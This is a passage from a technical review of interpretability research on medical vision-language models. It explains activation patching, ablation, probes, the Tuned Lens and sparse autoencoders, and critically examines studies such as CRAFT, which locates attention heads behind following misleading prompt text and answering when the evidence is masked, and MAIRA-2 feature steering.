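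Newer methods for medical questions therefore also measure the effect of the image. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues, 2026) presents CEBaG, which compares the probability of each word of the answer with and without the image. It combines this difference with how much the model's confidence varies from word to word. CEBaG requires no sampling, while semantic entropy needs 10 to 20 generated answers per question, according to the paper. *VIHD* (2026) masks image tokens in the layers where the answer depends most on them, then uses the resulting answers to adjust the semantic entropy. These methods should help detect answers that come from the wording of the question. They are less likely to detect answers based on the wrong part of the image, because a chest drain can change the probabilities as much as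 a collapsed lung does.

The audit's probes provide a rough test of whether hidden states can warn of errors in a medical setting. Qwen2.5-VL answered "No" to every pneumothorax question on ChestX-ray14, so its wrong answers were exactly the films with a pneumothorax. A probe's AUROC for detecting the disease is therefore also its AUROC for detecting errors. For the last layer it was 0.545, far below the 0.971 reached with Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the same family, on photographs of everyday objects. A probe trained on errors across many findings might do better, but it can't flag a missed pneumothorax if the hidden state contains almost no information about it.

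## Which internal components make a model follow misleading text or answer without evidence?

Suppose a model correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, then switches to "No" when someone adds "Evidence: there is no pneumothorax" to the prompt. Researchers can find which parts of the model caused the switch, which a probe or an attention map would not show, by changing parts of the model while it runs and measuring how much the answer changes.

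### How activation patching works

Activation patching compares three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the model receives an ordinary input and the researcher saves its internal values. In the corrupted run, the researcher alters the input to remove the evidence for the answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but the researcher replaces one internal value with the one saved from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards the clean one, that value carries information that affects the answer.

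Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, define the indirect effect of a component $C$ as

$$\text{IE}(C) = \Delta_{\text{patched}}(C) - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the answer margin, correct answer minus incorrect answer. The total effect, $\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$, is the most that a patch would normally recover.

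For the pneumothorax film, the margin is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". Suppose the margin is +2.0 in the clean run and −1.0 after the researcher adds noise to the image tokens, so the total effect is 3.0. Restoring the output of the attention step in layer 20 raises the margin to +0.5, which returns the answer to "Yes". The indirect effect is 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5, half of the total. Restoring the output of the feed-forward step in layer 8 raises the margin only to −0.7, an indirect effect of 0.3, and the answer stays "No".

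The meaning of an indirect effect depends on how the input was corrupted. Liu and colleagues add enough random noise to every image token to reduce accuracy to chance. This removes nearly all the information the model could get from the image, so a large indirect effect could involve any of it. The noise also produces hidden states unlike those that occurred in training. If the clean and corrupted runs instead differ only in one sentence or one edited region of the X-ray, the effect concerns that sentence or region.

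### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero, while patching replaces it with the component's output from another run. The two methods can give different results for the same attention head. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the margin for the wrong answer with an ordinary prompt and 1.5 with a misleading one. In the misleading run, patching in the head's output from the ordinary prompt lowers the margin by 1.0, which is the part due to the misleading text. Setting the output to zero lowers it by 1.5, because this also removes the 0.5 that the head adds with an ordinary prompt.

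A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if restoring that component alone brings the behaviour back. For example, suppose two heads each carry information about the edge of the collapsed lung, and later layers need only one copy. Each head is sufficient, because restoring it in the corrupted run brings back "Yes", but neither is necessary, because the answer stays the same when only one is removed from the clean run. Removing heads one at a time would therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that both were irrelevant.

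The reverse can also happen when later layers need both heads. Removing either one then destroys the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it. Testing whether certain heads cause an error therefore requires both removing and restoring them, preferably in groups as well as individually.

### Two failures and how CRAFT locates them

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) applies these methods to medical questions and studies two failures. In arbitration failure, the model reads the image correctly until a sentence in the prompt contradicts the image. In brake failure, the model still gives a definite answer after the researchers black out the relevant part of the image, although the prompt allows it to answer "unknown".

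Their main examples are Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, and InternVL3.5 4B, a general-purpose one. Both models have 36 layers of 32 attention heads each, or 1,152 in all. They also tested the 7B and 14B versions of Hulu-Med and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B.

For misleading text, the researchers first looked for the layers involved. They ran the same image and question with a text that did not conflict with the image, saved the hidden states, and copied them into the run with the misleading text, one layer at a time. The conflict score of layer $l$ is

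$$S(l) = |\delta_{\text{conflict}} - \delta_{\text{base}}| - |\delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \delta_{\text{base}}|$$

Here $\delta$ is the margin in the opposite direction, wrong answer minus correct answer. Suppose it is −2 without the misleading text, +1 with it, and −1.5 after patching layer 15. The text raised the margin by 3, and 0.5 of that remains after the patch, so the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

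The two prompts can differ in length, so the researchers replaced only the hidden states of the eight tokens nearest the answer. Scores were high across several middle layers, 12 to 17 in Hulu-Med 4B and 14 to 20 in InternVL3.5.

The score was also high in the last few layers because the hidden state at the answer position nearly determines the answer there. Copying that state from the clean run therefore restores the clean answer regardless of where the conflict arose. The researchers recognised this pattern in layers 32 to 35 of Hulu-Med 4B, where layer scores were high but removing individual heads had almost no effect.

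They then removed heads one at a time within the selected layers by scaling each head's output to nearly zero. A head had to meet two criteria:

- Removing it lowers the margin for the misleading answer by more than a set threshold.
- Removing it lowers accuracy on prompts without misleading text by less than another threshold.

In Hulu-Med 4B, the heads that met both criteria were in layers 12 to 22. When the misleading text came before the question, the researchers selected six heads, about 0.5% of the model's total.

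For masked images, the researchers weakened each layer's heads to a fifth of their normal strength and measured how much the probability of "unknown" rose. The layers with the largest effect were 31 to 35 in Hulu-Med 4B and 25 to 35 in InternVL3.5. They again selected heads that had a large effect and did little damage to ordinary answers, which left six heads in Hulu-Med 4B and seven in InternVL3.5. The researchers call these "brake heads", but the heads make the model more likely to answer, since removing them makes it abstain more often.

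The researchers take the lack of overlap between the two sets of heads as evidence of separate mechanisms. On SLAKE, Hulu-Med 4B had ten heads in one set and six in the other, with no shared heads. But two random sets of those sizes drawn from 1,152 heads would also share none about 95% of the time. The difference in depth is better evidence, though the sets are less clearly separated by depth than the researchers describe. They list layer 34 among the main layers for misleading text in InternVL3.5, but that layer is also within the range they found for masked images.

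### Does removing the heads stop the model from following misleading text?

The researchers placed the misleading sentence at the start of the prompt, just before the question, or just before the answer. They compared the selected heads with the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows, for the last two positions, the percentage of VQA-RAD test questions on which each model gave the misleading answer.

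| Model | Before question: all heads | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed | Before answer: all heads | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | 44.6 | 40.8 | 14.4 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 70.3 |
| Hulu-Med 7B | 36.5 | 35.2 | 14.7 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 67.5 |
| Hulu-Med 14B | 10.6 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 21.7 | 24.0 | 7.4 | 60.6 | 77.7 | 19.4 |
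| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.2 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 34.0 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones. For Hulu-Med 4B, the result was similar on the questions used to select the heads (15.1%) and on the test questions (14.4%), so the selection did not overfit much. With misleading text in the prompt, removing the heads raised accuracy from 63.4% to 88.4% when the correct answer was "yes" and from 46.8% to 94.4% when it was "no", so the improvement isn't just a general shift towards one answer.

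Removing the selected heads works less well when the misleading text comes just before the answer. Hulu-Med 4B still followed the text on 70.3% of the questions. The researchers suggest that the text then has a shorter route to the output, which bypasses these heads. In one VQA-RAD example, removal lowered the margin for the misleading answer from 4.04 to 0.89, so the heads contributed to the error but did not fully account for it. Free-text answers also improved less. Hulu-Med 4B repeated the misleading claim in 39.6% of them before removal and 21.8% afterwards, compared with 35.7% when random heads were removed instead.

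The number of heads is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the selection thresholds. With stricter thresholds, removing only two heads in Hulu-Med 4B lowered the rate of following misleading text from 44.6% to 24.6%, while removing the 31 heads selected with looser thresholds lowered it to 22.1%. The six heads are useful targets for an intervention but not a complete list of the components responsible.

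Heads were selected for their effect on the margin and for doing little damage to ordinary answers. In Hulu-Med 4B, six heads chosen only for doing little damage left the rate of following misleading text at 44.4%, so the effect on the margin was clearly worth measuring. In InternVL3.5, ten heads chosen only for doing little damage lowered that rate to 7.4%, the same as heads that met both criteria. If these heads came from the same middle layers, the layers may matter more in that model than the particular heads. Random heads from those layers would be a stronger control than random heads from the whole network.

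The description of the test questions is also inconsistent with the reported results. The researchers write that they kept only questions on which the model switches to the wrong answer when it sees the misleading text. If so, the model should follow the misleading text on 100% of these questions before any intervention, not 44.6%. The comparison between selected and random heads can still be valid, but 44.6% isn't a reliable estimate of how often misleading text would change the model's answers in practice.

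### What else might removing these heads change?

In a hospital, most text that accompanies an X-ray is useful. For example, a referral may correctly mention a recent lung biopsy, which makes a pneumothorax more likely. The selected heads might help the model use any statement about the answer, whether true or false. If so, removing them would make the model ignore useful text as well as misleading text.

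The CRAFT researchers could have tested this. For each question, they wrote a supporting sentence that stated the correct answer, and they used these sentences to choose the questions. But they did not report how often the model followed the supporting sentences after they removed the heads. That test would also be limited, because the model already answered these questions correctly without help. A better test would add a true, relevant sentence to questions that the model gets wrong from the image alone, and check whether the sentence still helps after the heads are removed.

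On prompts without misleading text, Hulu-Med 4B lost 3.6% of its correct answers on VQA-RAD after the researchers removed the six heads. It is unclear whether removing random heads does more damage, because they report a loss of 5.1% in one table and 3.3% in another. Their "correct to wrong" rate of 0.5% is for prompts with misleading text, so it doesn't measure damage to ordinary use.

All of these tests used questions that the model answered correctly from the image. When the researchers repeated the search on a set of questions where the model got only half right, the heads they found overlapped with the original heads by just 10–25%. The heads from the main experiment therefore do little to explain the missed pneumothoraces in Kale and Bajwa's audit, where the models were wrong before anyone added misleading text.

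The heads transferred between datasets. Those selected on SLAKE lowered Hulu-Med 4B's rate of following on VQA-RAD by 30.8 percentage points, about as much as heads selected on VQA-RAD itself. Heads selected in InternVL3.5 also lowered Hulu-Med 4B's rate, by 18.0 points. This is surprising because heads in the same position in two models, such as head 5 in layer 15, are normally unrelated. The developers probably built both models on the same language model, since the two have the same number of layers and heads and use vectors of the same length. If so, the transfer is weaker evidence of a mechanism common to different architectures.

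Developers who can retrain the model can also fine-tune it on examples of misleading text. In Hulu-Med 4B, this lowered the rate of following misleading text from 44.6% to 22.3%, and combining it with the removal of attention heads lowered the rate to 10.8%.

### Does the model abstain when it should?

For the second failure, the researchers took only questions that the model had answered correctly with the intact image, blacked out the relevant region, and counted how often the model answered "unknown". The table gives the SLAKE results in percent. The last column comes from a separate test on intact images, with the same heads removed.

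| Model | Abstains on masked images: all heads | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed | Correct answers lost on intact images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | 37.9 | 45.5 | 65.2 | 9.3 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 22.6 | 16.1 | 32.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.4 | 47.7 | 55.3 | 6.8 |

Removing the selected heads raised Hulu-Med 4B's abstention by 27.3 points, but removing random heads also raised it by 7.6, so part of the improvement does not depend on which heads are removed. On HealMed-VQA, another set of medical image questions, removing the selected heads raised abstention from 78.4% to 98.2%, compared with 86.8% for random heads. InternVL3.5's result on SLAKE is much less certain because it reflects an increase from 7 to 10 of 31 images.

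More abstention is an improvement only if the model still answers when the evidence is visible. A model that always answered "unknown" would score 100% on the masked images. Zhu and colleagues did not report how often the models in CRAFT abstained on intact images. Their "unknown to other" measure counts masked images on which the model stopped abstaining, so it doesn't provide this rate.

Hulu-Med 4B answered all of these questions correctly before the intervention, so the 9.3% of correct answers it lost must have become either "unknown" or wrong. Needless abstention on these questions is therefore between 0% and 9.3%. In the main text, the researchers describe the intervention as not degrading correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with this loss. Their results for random heads again differ between tables, with a loss of 11.6% in one and 3.1% in another.

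Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the evidence is missing. Removing the heads in Hulu-Med 4B adds about 27 abstentions per 100 masked images and loses about 9 correct answers per 100 intact ones. If intact images are more than three times as common as unusable ones, which is likely in most hospitals, the lost answers outnumber the added abstentions. A hospital might still accept this if a confident answer without evidence does much more harm than a needless "unknown", but it would need to know how many of the lost answers became "unknown" and how many became wrong. In InternVL3.5, the intervention added 9.7 abstentions per 100 masked images and lost 11.1 correct answers per 100 intact ones, which is a poor trade even if half the images are unusable.

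The researchers also added noise to the relevant region instead of masking it. With the weakest noise, removing the same six heads raised Hulu-Med 4B's abstention rate from 1.8% to 35.5%. With the strongest, it rose from 11.6% to 43.6%. The increase was 32 to 34 points at every noise level. This looks more like a general increase in the tendency to answer "unknown" than an improvement in judging whether there is enough evidence, which should have raised abstention more when the noise hid more of the evidence. However, the effect must be weaker on intact images, where abstention rose by at most 9.3 points, so the model still distinguishes to some extent between intact and damaged images.

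The researchers could settle much of this by covering an irrelevant part of each image with a black rectangle of the same size, as Lotfinia and colleagues did in their occlusion tests, and counting "unknown" answers separately from wrong ones. A model that had learned to recognise missing evidence would answer "unknown" when the rectangle covered the finding but not when it covered something else.

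### The Tuned Lens and the paired probes

The CRAFT researchers used two further methods to follow the answer through the layers of Hulu-Med 4B. The first, the Tuned Lens, estimates which answer the model would give if it had to stop at an earlier layer. For each layer $l$, it computes scores for the vocabulary as

$$\text{scores}_l = W_U(A_l h_l + b_l) + b_U$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state, $W_U$ and $b_U$ are the weights and constants that turn a vector into vocabulary scores, and $A_l$ and $b_l$ are a matrix and vector learned for that layer. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the scores predict the model's final output as closely as possible. An older method, the logit lens, skips this training and applies the model's own output step directly to each hidden state.

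The margin for the wrong answer stayed negative in every layer without misleading text, but became positive between layers 18 and 25 when the text was added. This is about the depth where the researchers had found the selected heads. After they removed those heads, the margin stayed negative through those layers.

This supports the layer results, but it isn't independent proof that the heads cause the error. The Tuned Lens learns to predict the final answer, so when removing heads changes that answer, the estimates from the layers after those heads will usually change too. A positive margin at layer 20 means that the answer is predictable from that layer, but later layers could still reverse it.

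The second method uses two linear probes at each layer. Probe A predicts whether the prompt contains misleading text, and Probe B predicts whether the model will follow it. Probe A reached an AUROC above 0.97 around layers 17 to 21, and Probe B peaked three to five layers later. Removing the heads made Probe B much worse, but Probe A still worked. The researchers conclude that the model first detects the conflict and then commits to an answer, and that the heads control the second step.

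Probe A may have had an easier task than detecting a conflict between text and image. It had to separate prompts with an inserted false statement from clean ones, which it could do by detecting the insertion alone. A harder test would give the probe true and false statements in the same format. The intervention itself partly explains Probe B's decline. Once the model rarely follows the misleading text, few cases remain to predict, and hidden states that used to precede a wrong answer may now precede a correct one.

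For masked images, Probe B best predicted whether the model would answer or abstain at layers 22 to 27, which is puzzling because the heads that supposedly control this come later, in layers 31 to 35. The researchers suggest that the model settles on an answer by about layer 24 and that the late heads enforce it. Removing the late heads can't change the hidden states in earlier layers during the same run, so any change in Probe B's performance at those layers must come from changes in the model's answers, which are what the probe has to predict.

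The probes and the Tuned Lens don't intervene on the model, so they don't test necessity or sufficiency, although the abstract presents them as verifying both. Removing the selected heads shows that they are partly necessary for following misleading text. To test sufficiency, the researchers could copy those heads' outputs from a run with misleading text into a run without it, and check whether the model gives the wrong answer.

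### Patching one token or the whole image

Two studies of general-purpose models used similar methods on photographs. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters 493 images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour each object was. A model that answers "yellow" may have failed to detect the blue, or may have detected it and still given the usual colour of bananas.

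The evidence favours the second explanation for these images. In the seven smaller models, linear probes could decode the colour from the hidden states after only a tenth of the layers, with AUCs of at least 0.86. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether or not the model then answered correctly. However, a banana's colour is a large and simple feature, and the corresponding trace in the pneumothorax audit was weak, so the explanation may not apply to medical errors.

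The researchers then patched hidden states from a photo of a yellow banana into the model's run on the blue one, using 100 images for each of nine models. They chose a layer partway through each network, such as layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.5, and counted how often the answer changed from the colour in the image to the usual colour.

| Positions patched | Answers changed to the usual colour (%) |
|---|---|
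| Last token only | 0–1 |
| All text tokens | 0–2 |
| All image tokens | 51–84 |
| All tokens | 60–84 |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that patching the last token, a standard method for text-only models, fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over many tokens. This holds for the layers they tested but can't hold for every layer. The first word of the answer depends only on the last token's hidden state in the final layer, so copying that state from another run would always reproduce the first word of that run's answer. Still, a researcher who patched only the last token at a middle layer could wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't influence the answer.

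The experiment provides less evidence about why models sometimes answer "yellow" for a blue banana. Patching in every image token from a photograph of a yellow banana largely replaces the original image, so "yellow" then accurately describes what the model has received. Nothing in that photograph would push the answer towards "blue", yet the study treats the lack of changes in that direction as evidence about the mechanism. A photograph of a red banana would be a better source, because a change to "red" would mean the model was following the patched image, while a change to "yellow" would mean it was falling back on its expectation.

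### Two pathways behind invented objects

Liu and colleagues studied errors in which a model reports an object that isn't in the image. They asked five general-purpose models 1,000 questions each from the hardest part of the POPE benchmark, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph. They corrupted the image tokens with noise, then restored one attention step or one feed-forward step at a time.

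They assigned each step to a "visual grounding pathway" if its indirect effect was larger on questions the model answered correctly, or to a "hallucination pathway" if the effect was larger on questions where the model invented an object. Qwen3-VL-8B had 14 grounding steps and 12 hallucination steps. In all five models, the grounding steps were mostly in the middle and later layers, while the hallucination steps were concentrated in the early layers and at the ends of the network.

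The researchers tested the hallucination pathway by scaling down its outputs, usually to a quarter or a half. They chose the scale on 100 questions and measured the effect on 400 others. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of absent objects that the model reported.

| Model | Hallucination pathway scaled down | Random steps scaled down |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.4 | +1.1 |
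| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −14.0 | +7.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | −10.0 | +0.7 |

These reductions may partly reflect a greater tendency to answer "no". Liu and colleagues report that the intervention lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Half of the questions concern absent objects, so a 14-point fall in false "yes" answers should raise overall accuracy by 7 points if nothing else changes. If accuracy only stayed level, the model's miss rate for objects that were present must have risen by about 14 points, so a radiologist would see fewer invented findings but more missed ones.

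Setting the grounding pathway to zero reduced every model's accuracy to 50–51%, which is chance. Because accuracy fell only slightly when the other pathway was suppressed, the researchers infer that the two have different functions. However, they don't report the effect of setting the same number of random steps to zero, and losing 11 to 29 whole steps might disable a model whatever those steps do.

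The term "grounding" may also be too strong, because the grounding steps may carry whatever answer the model is going to give. When the model invented an object, restoring these steps pushed the answer towards the invented object rather than the truth. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the steps carry the model's expectations instead of the image. A simpler explanation is that the clean run also gave the wrong answer on those questions, so restoring its values moves the answer back towards the mistake.

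Their study does show why testing components in groups is useful. On average, restoring a whole pathway at once had only 32% as large an effect as the sum of the effects of its individual steps. Much of the information is therefore duplicated, as in the example of the two heads that carry the same evidence.

### How far can the three studies be compared?

| | CRAFT | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
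|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Following false text, or answering when the evidence is masked | Giving an object's usual colour | Reporting an absent object |
| Difference between the runs | A sentence in the prompt | The colour of an object | Noise on the image tokens |
| Values patched | Hidden states of eight tokens near the answer | Hidden states of one, some or all tokens | Output of one attention or feed-forward step |
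| Components suppressed | Single attention heads | None | Whole attention or feed-forward steps |

CRAFT got clear results by patching a few tokens near the answer, while patching the last token changed almost nothing in the banana experiment. These findings are compatible because the two experiments change different inputs. In CRAFT, both runs use the same image but different text, so the information to be replaced is in the text tokens and later reaches the answer position. In the banana experiment, the text is the same and the image tokens differ. Patching works at the positions that store the difference between the two inputs at the patched layer, and those positions depend on the experiment as well as the model.

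In both CRAFT and the study by Liu and colleagues, suppressing selected components reduced an error more than suppressing random ones, which sometimes made the error worse. The studies seem to disagree about which layers matter in Qwen3-VL-8B. CRAFT found the heads for misleading text in layers 14 to 24 of 36, while Liu and colleagues found the hallucination pathway mainly in early layers and at the ends of the network. These results may be compatible, because believing a false sentence and inventing an object are different errors, and an attention step contains 32 heads that may have different functions. Researchers could check this by scaling down the 12 hallucination steps on CRAFT's misleading prompts and removing CRAFT's heads on the POPE questions. If each intervention corrected only the error it was designed for, the two errors would probably have separate causes in that model.

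## Can a model's internal states be broken down into clinical concepts?

Probes and patching test only for information the researcher has chosen in advance, such as a pneumothorax or a misleading sentence. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose beforehand. It is a separate network that learns to express a model's hidden states as sums of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. If the features turned out to be clinical concepts, a developer could use them to see what a model had detected in an X-ray, including shortcuts nobody had thought to test for.

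### Why one neuron can respond to several concepts

A single neuron (one number in the hidden state) often responds to many unrelated concepts, so looking at which inputs make it large rarely isolates one concept. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A network represents each concept as a direction in its hidden states, and it represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so the directions have to overlap.

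Suppose a hidden state has only two neurons and the model has to represent three concepts: effusion (E), pneumothorax (P) and chest drain (D). It can give them directions 120° apart:

$$d_E = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_P = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_D = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first neuron rises with an effusion and falls with a pneumothorax or a drain. The second rises with a pneumothorax and falls with a drain. Neither neuron corresponds to one concept, although each concept has its own direction. The arrangement works only if few concepts are present at once. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors add up to (0, 0), which is also the hidden state for a film with none of them.

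### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a list of feature activations $h$, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$s and $b$s are learned weights and constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be completely off. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

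$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, encourages the SAE to use few features. The model under study stays frozen.

In the toy example, let the SAE have three features whose encoder and decoder both use the directions above, with all the constants at zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. A film with an effusion of strength 2 has the hidden state (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into activations of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which matches the hidden state exactly. The loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

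If the film shows an effusion and a pneumothorax, both of strength 2, the hidden state is (1, 1.73). The dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so the SAE activates the correct two features, but at half their true strength. Overlapping directions cause this kind of error even when the dictionary is perfect. Here the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), the squared error is 1, and the loss is 1.2.

The loss can also be lower for a dictionary that merges two clinical concepts. A film with a pneumothorax and a drain, both of strength 2, has the hidden state (−2, 0). Two separate features can reconstruct it exactly with activations of 2 each, at a penalty of 0.4. A single merged feature pointing towards (−1, 0) can do the same with one activation of 2, at a penalty of 0.2. The loss has no term for clinical meaning, so if pneumothoraces and drains often appear together in the training films, it pushes the SAE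 towards learning "pneumothorax with drain" as one feature.

Newer designs change how the SAE limits the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the hidden state from smaller parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole, which is meant to stop general features from splitting into many narrow ones.

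### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a direction, but researchers have to work out afterwards what the feature represents. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur et al., 2025) used a common two-step method to label the features of MAIRA-2, Microsoft's report-writing model. For each feature, GPT-4o was first given 50 short texts, half of which activated the feature strongly and half not at all, and asked to describe the pattern concisely. GPT-4o then used that description to predict whether the feature would be active on each of up to 200 new texts, shown one at a time.

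The score for a label is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

where precision is the share of predicted activations that were real and recall is the share of real activations that GPT-4o predicted. Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, which is right for coin flips on a balanced set. But a label so vague that it fits every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.67. One MAIRA-2 feature was active on 86.8% of the sampled tokens, had a generic label about comparison with earlier images, and scored exactly 0.67. Scores up to about that level are therefore weak evidence that a label is informative.

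Human reviewers may label the same feature differently. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". They recommend that researchers keep every label and report how often the reviewers agreed.

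### What did the SAE find in MAIRA-2?

Bouzid and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on hidden states from layer 15 of MAIRA-2's language model, which has 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. They used 158,555 examples from MIMIC-CXR, which was also part of MAIRA-2's training data. The SAE expands each state of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which 256 are active on average. An SAE with four times as many features reconstructed the states better, but labelling them would have cost more.

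Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The best labels were often more specific than the standard categories for chest X-rays. They included chest tube placement or removal, a tortuous aorta, an elevated hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm is too high), and the use of "however" to introduce a possible problem. Several features had nearly the same label as another, including two for atelectasis.

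The study lists 74 features that the researchers considered for steering, mostly because of their high scores. About two fifths concern devices or surgery. None is labelled simply as pneumothorax. The closest are a feature for changes in pneumothorax since an earlier scan (0.76) and one for changes after removal of a chest tube, "particularly pneumothorax assessment" (0.86). A developer using this dictionary would have trouble separating the disease from its treatment, though this doesn't show that MAIRA-2 uses tubes as a shortcut.

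The labels may also describe the text of reports more than the X-rays. GPT-4o received no images, and the SAE was trained almost entirely on text positions because its training data included only the last of each image's 1,369 tokens. Each example had at most three images, so at most about 1.4% of the 34.7 million hidden states came from image positions. The text included the radiologist's findings, so a feature labelled "presence of atelectasis" may respond to the word "atelectasis" rather than to collapsed lung. But text positions can also contain information from the image, so the two explanations are hard to separate without changing the X-ray while keeping the text fixed.

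The researchers acknowledge that they mistakenly reversed the order of the nested dictionaries during training, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable. Their table of settings also lists an eightfold expansion, although 16,384 features is a fourfold expansion. The 288 interpretable features therefore come from one imperfect SAE at one layer and are not an inventory of the concepts in MAIRA-2.

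### Steering MAIRA-2's reports

If a feature's direction represents a concept inside the model, adding that direction to the hidden states should bring the concept into the report. Bouzid and colleagues tested this on 67 features by changing the hidden state at every token while MAIRA-2 wrote:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha$ is 10 to add the concept or −10 to remove it. GPT-4o compared steered reports for 7,906 X-ray studies with the unsteered versions. It gave one score for changes related to the label (on-target) and another for all other changes in content (off-target), both from 0 to 1. The table shows some individual results.

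| Feature label | Direction | Unsteered report | Steered report | On-target | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | Added | New opacity, possible pneumonia | Lungs clear | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Pleural effusion | Added | No effusion | Small left effusion, possible atelectasis | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Findings notified by telephone | Added | No pneumothorax | Small right pneumothorax, new left effusion, no telephone call | 0.1 | 0.7 |
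| Atelectasis | Removed | Atelectasis, small effusion, drainage catheter | None of the three | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Pacemaker | Removed | Pacemaker | Pacemaker still present, aortic calcification omitted | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change. When a report changed, the changes were more often off-target than on-target. The clear-lungs feature had the highest share of reports with only on-target changes, at 11.3%. Adding the effusion feature produced both kinds of change in 27.4% of reports. For rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone notification, more than half of the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target ones.

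These were favourable conditions, because the researchers had looked for features that could be steered. But some attempts were bound to fail, since adding an effusion can't change a report that already describes effusions on both sides, and removing a finding does nothing if it was never there. The study also didn't compare the features with random directions of the same size, so it isn't clear how many of the off-target changes come from the chosen feature and how many from disturbing the hidden state at every token.

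A high on-target score shows that researchers can control the text, not that the steered report matches the X-ray. The clear-lungs example has perfect scores, even though steering removed a suspected pneumonia from the report. Other teams have since used SAE features in other models to try to remove invented findings from reports.

Features that worked well when added also tended to work well when removed (rank correlation 0.90). Among the features selected only for high label scores, those active more often tended to have larger on-target effects (0.40). Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the model represents common concepts better. A simpler possibility is that common concepts appear in more reports, so steering has more to change.

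### Features inside image encoders

Three other projects looked for features in the part of the system that processes the image. SAE-Rad, by Abdulaal and colleagues, was one of the first uses of SAEs on chest X-rays. *CXR-LanIC*, by Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), looked for features in a chest X-ray classifier. In March 2026, Wesp, Holland and colleagues extended the approach to CT and MRI in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*.

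| | SAE-Rad | CXR-LanIC | Wesp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model studied | RAD-DINO | Classifier built on BiomedCLIP | BiomedParse and DINOv3 |
| Data | Chest X-rays | Chest X-rays and their reports | CT and MRI slices of normal anatomy |
| Features | 49,152 | About 5,000, selected from 1.5 million | 8,192 |
| Labels | By Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from reports | Planned | By MedGemma 27B, from images and metadata |

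SAE-Rad uses its features to write reports. For each feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the radiologists' reports for the images that activated it most and described what they had in common. For a new X-ray, Claude received the descriptions of the active features and turned them into a report. On RadFact, which uses a language model to check each sentence against the radiologist's report, SAE-Rad scored 37.2, compared with 30.0 for copying the report of the most similar training image, 36.9 for the earlier model CheXagent, and 50.4 for MAIRA-2. A radiologist reviewed 30 reports from SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the copying method, and found that SAE-Rad's had almost half the rate of significant errors. However, one reader and 30 reports are too few to establish a clinical advantage.

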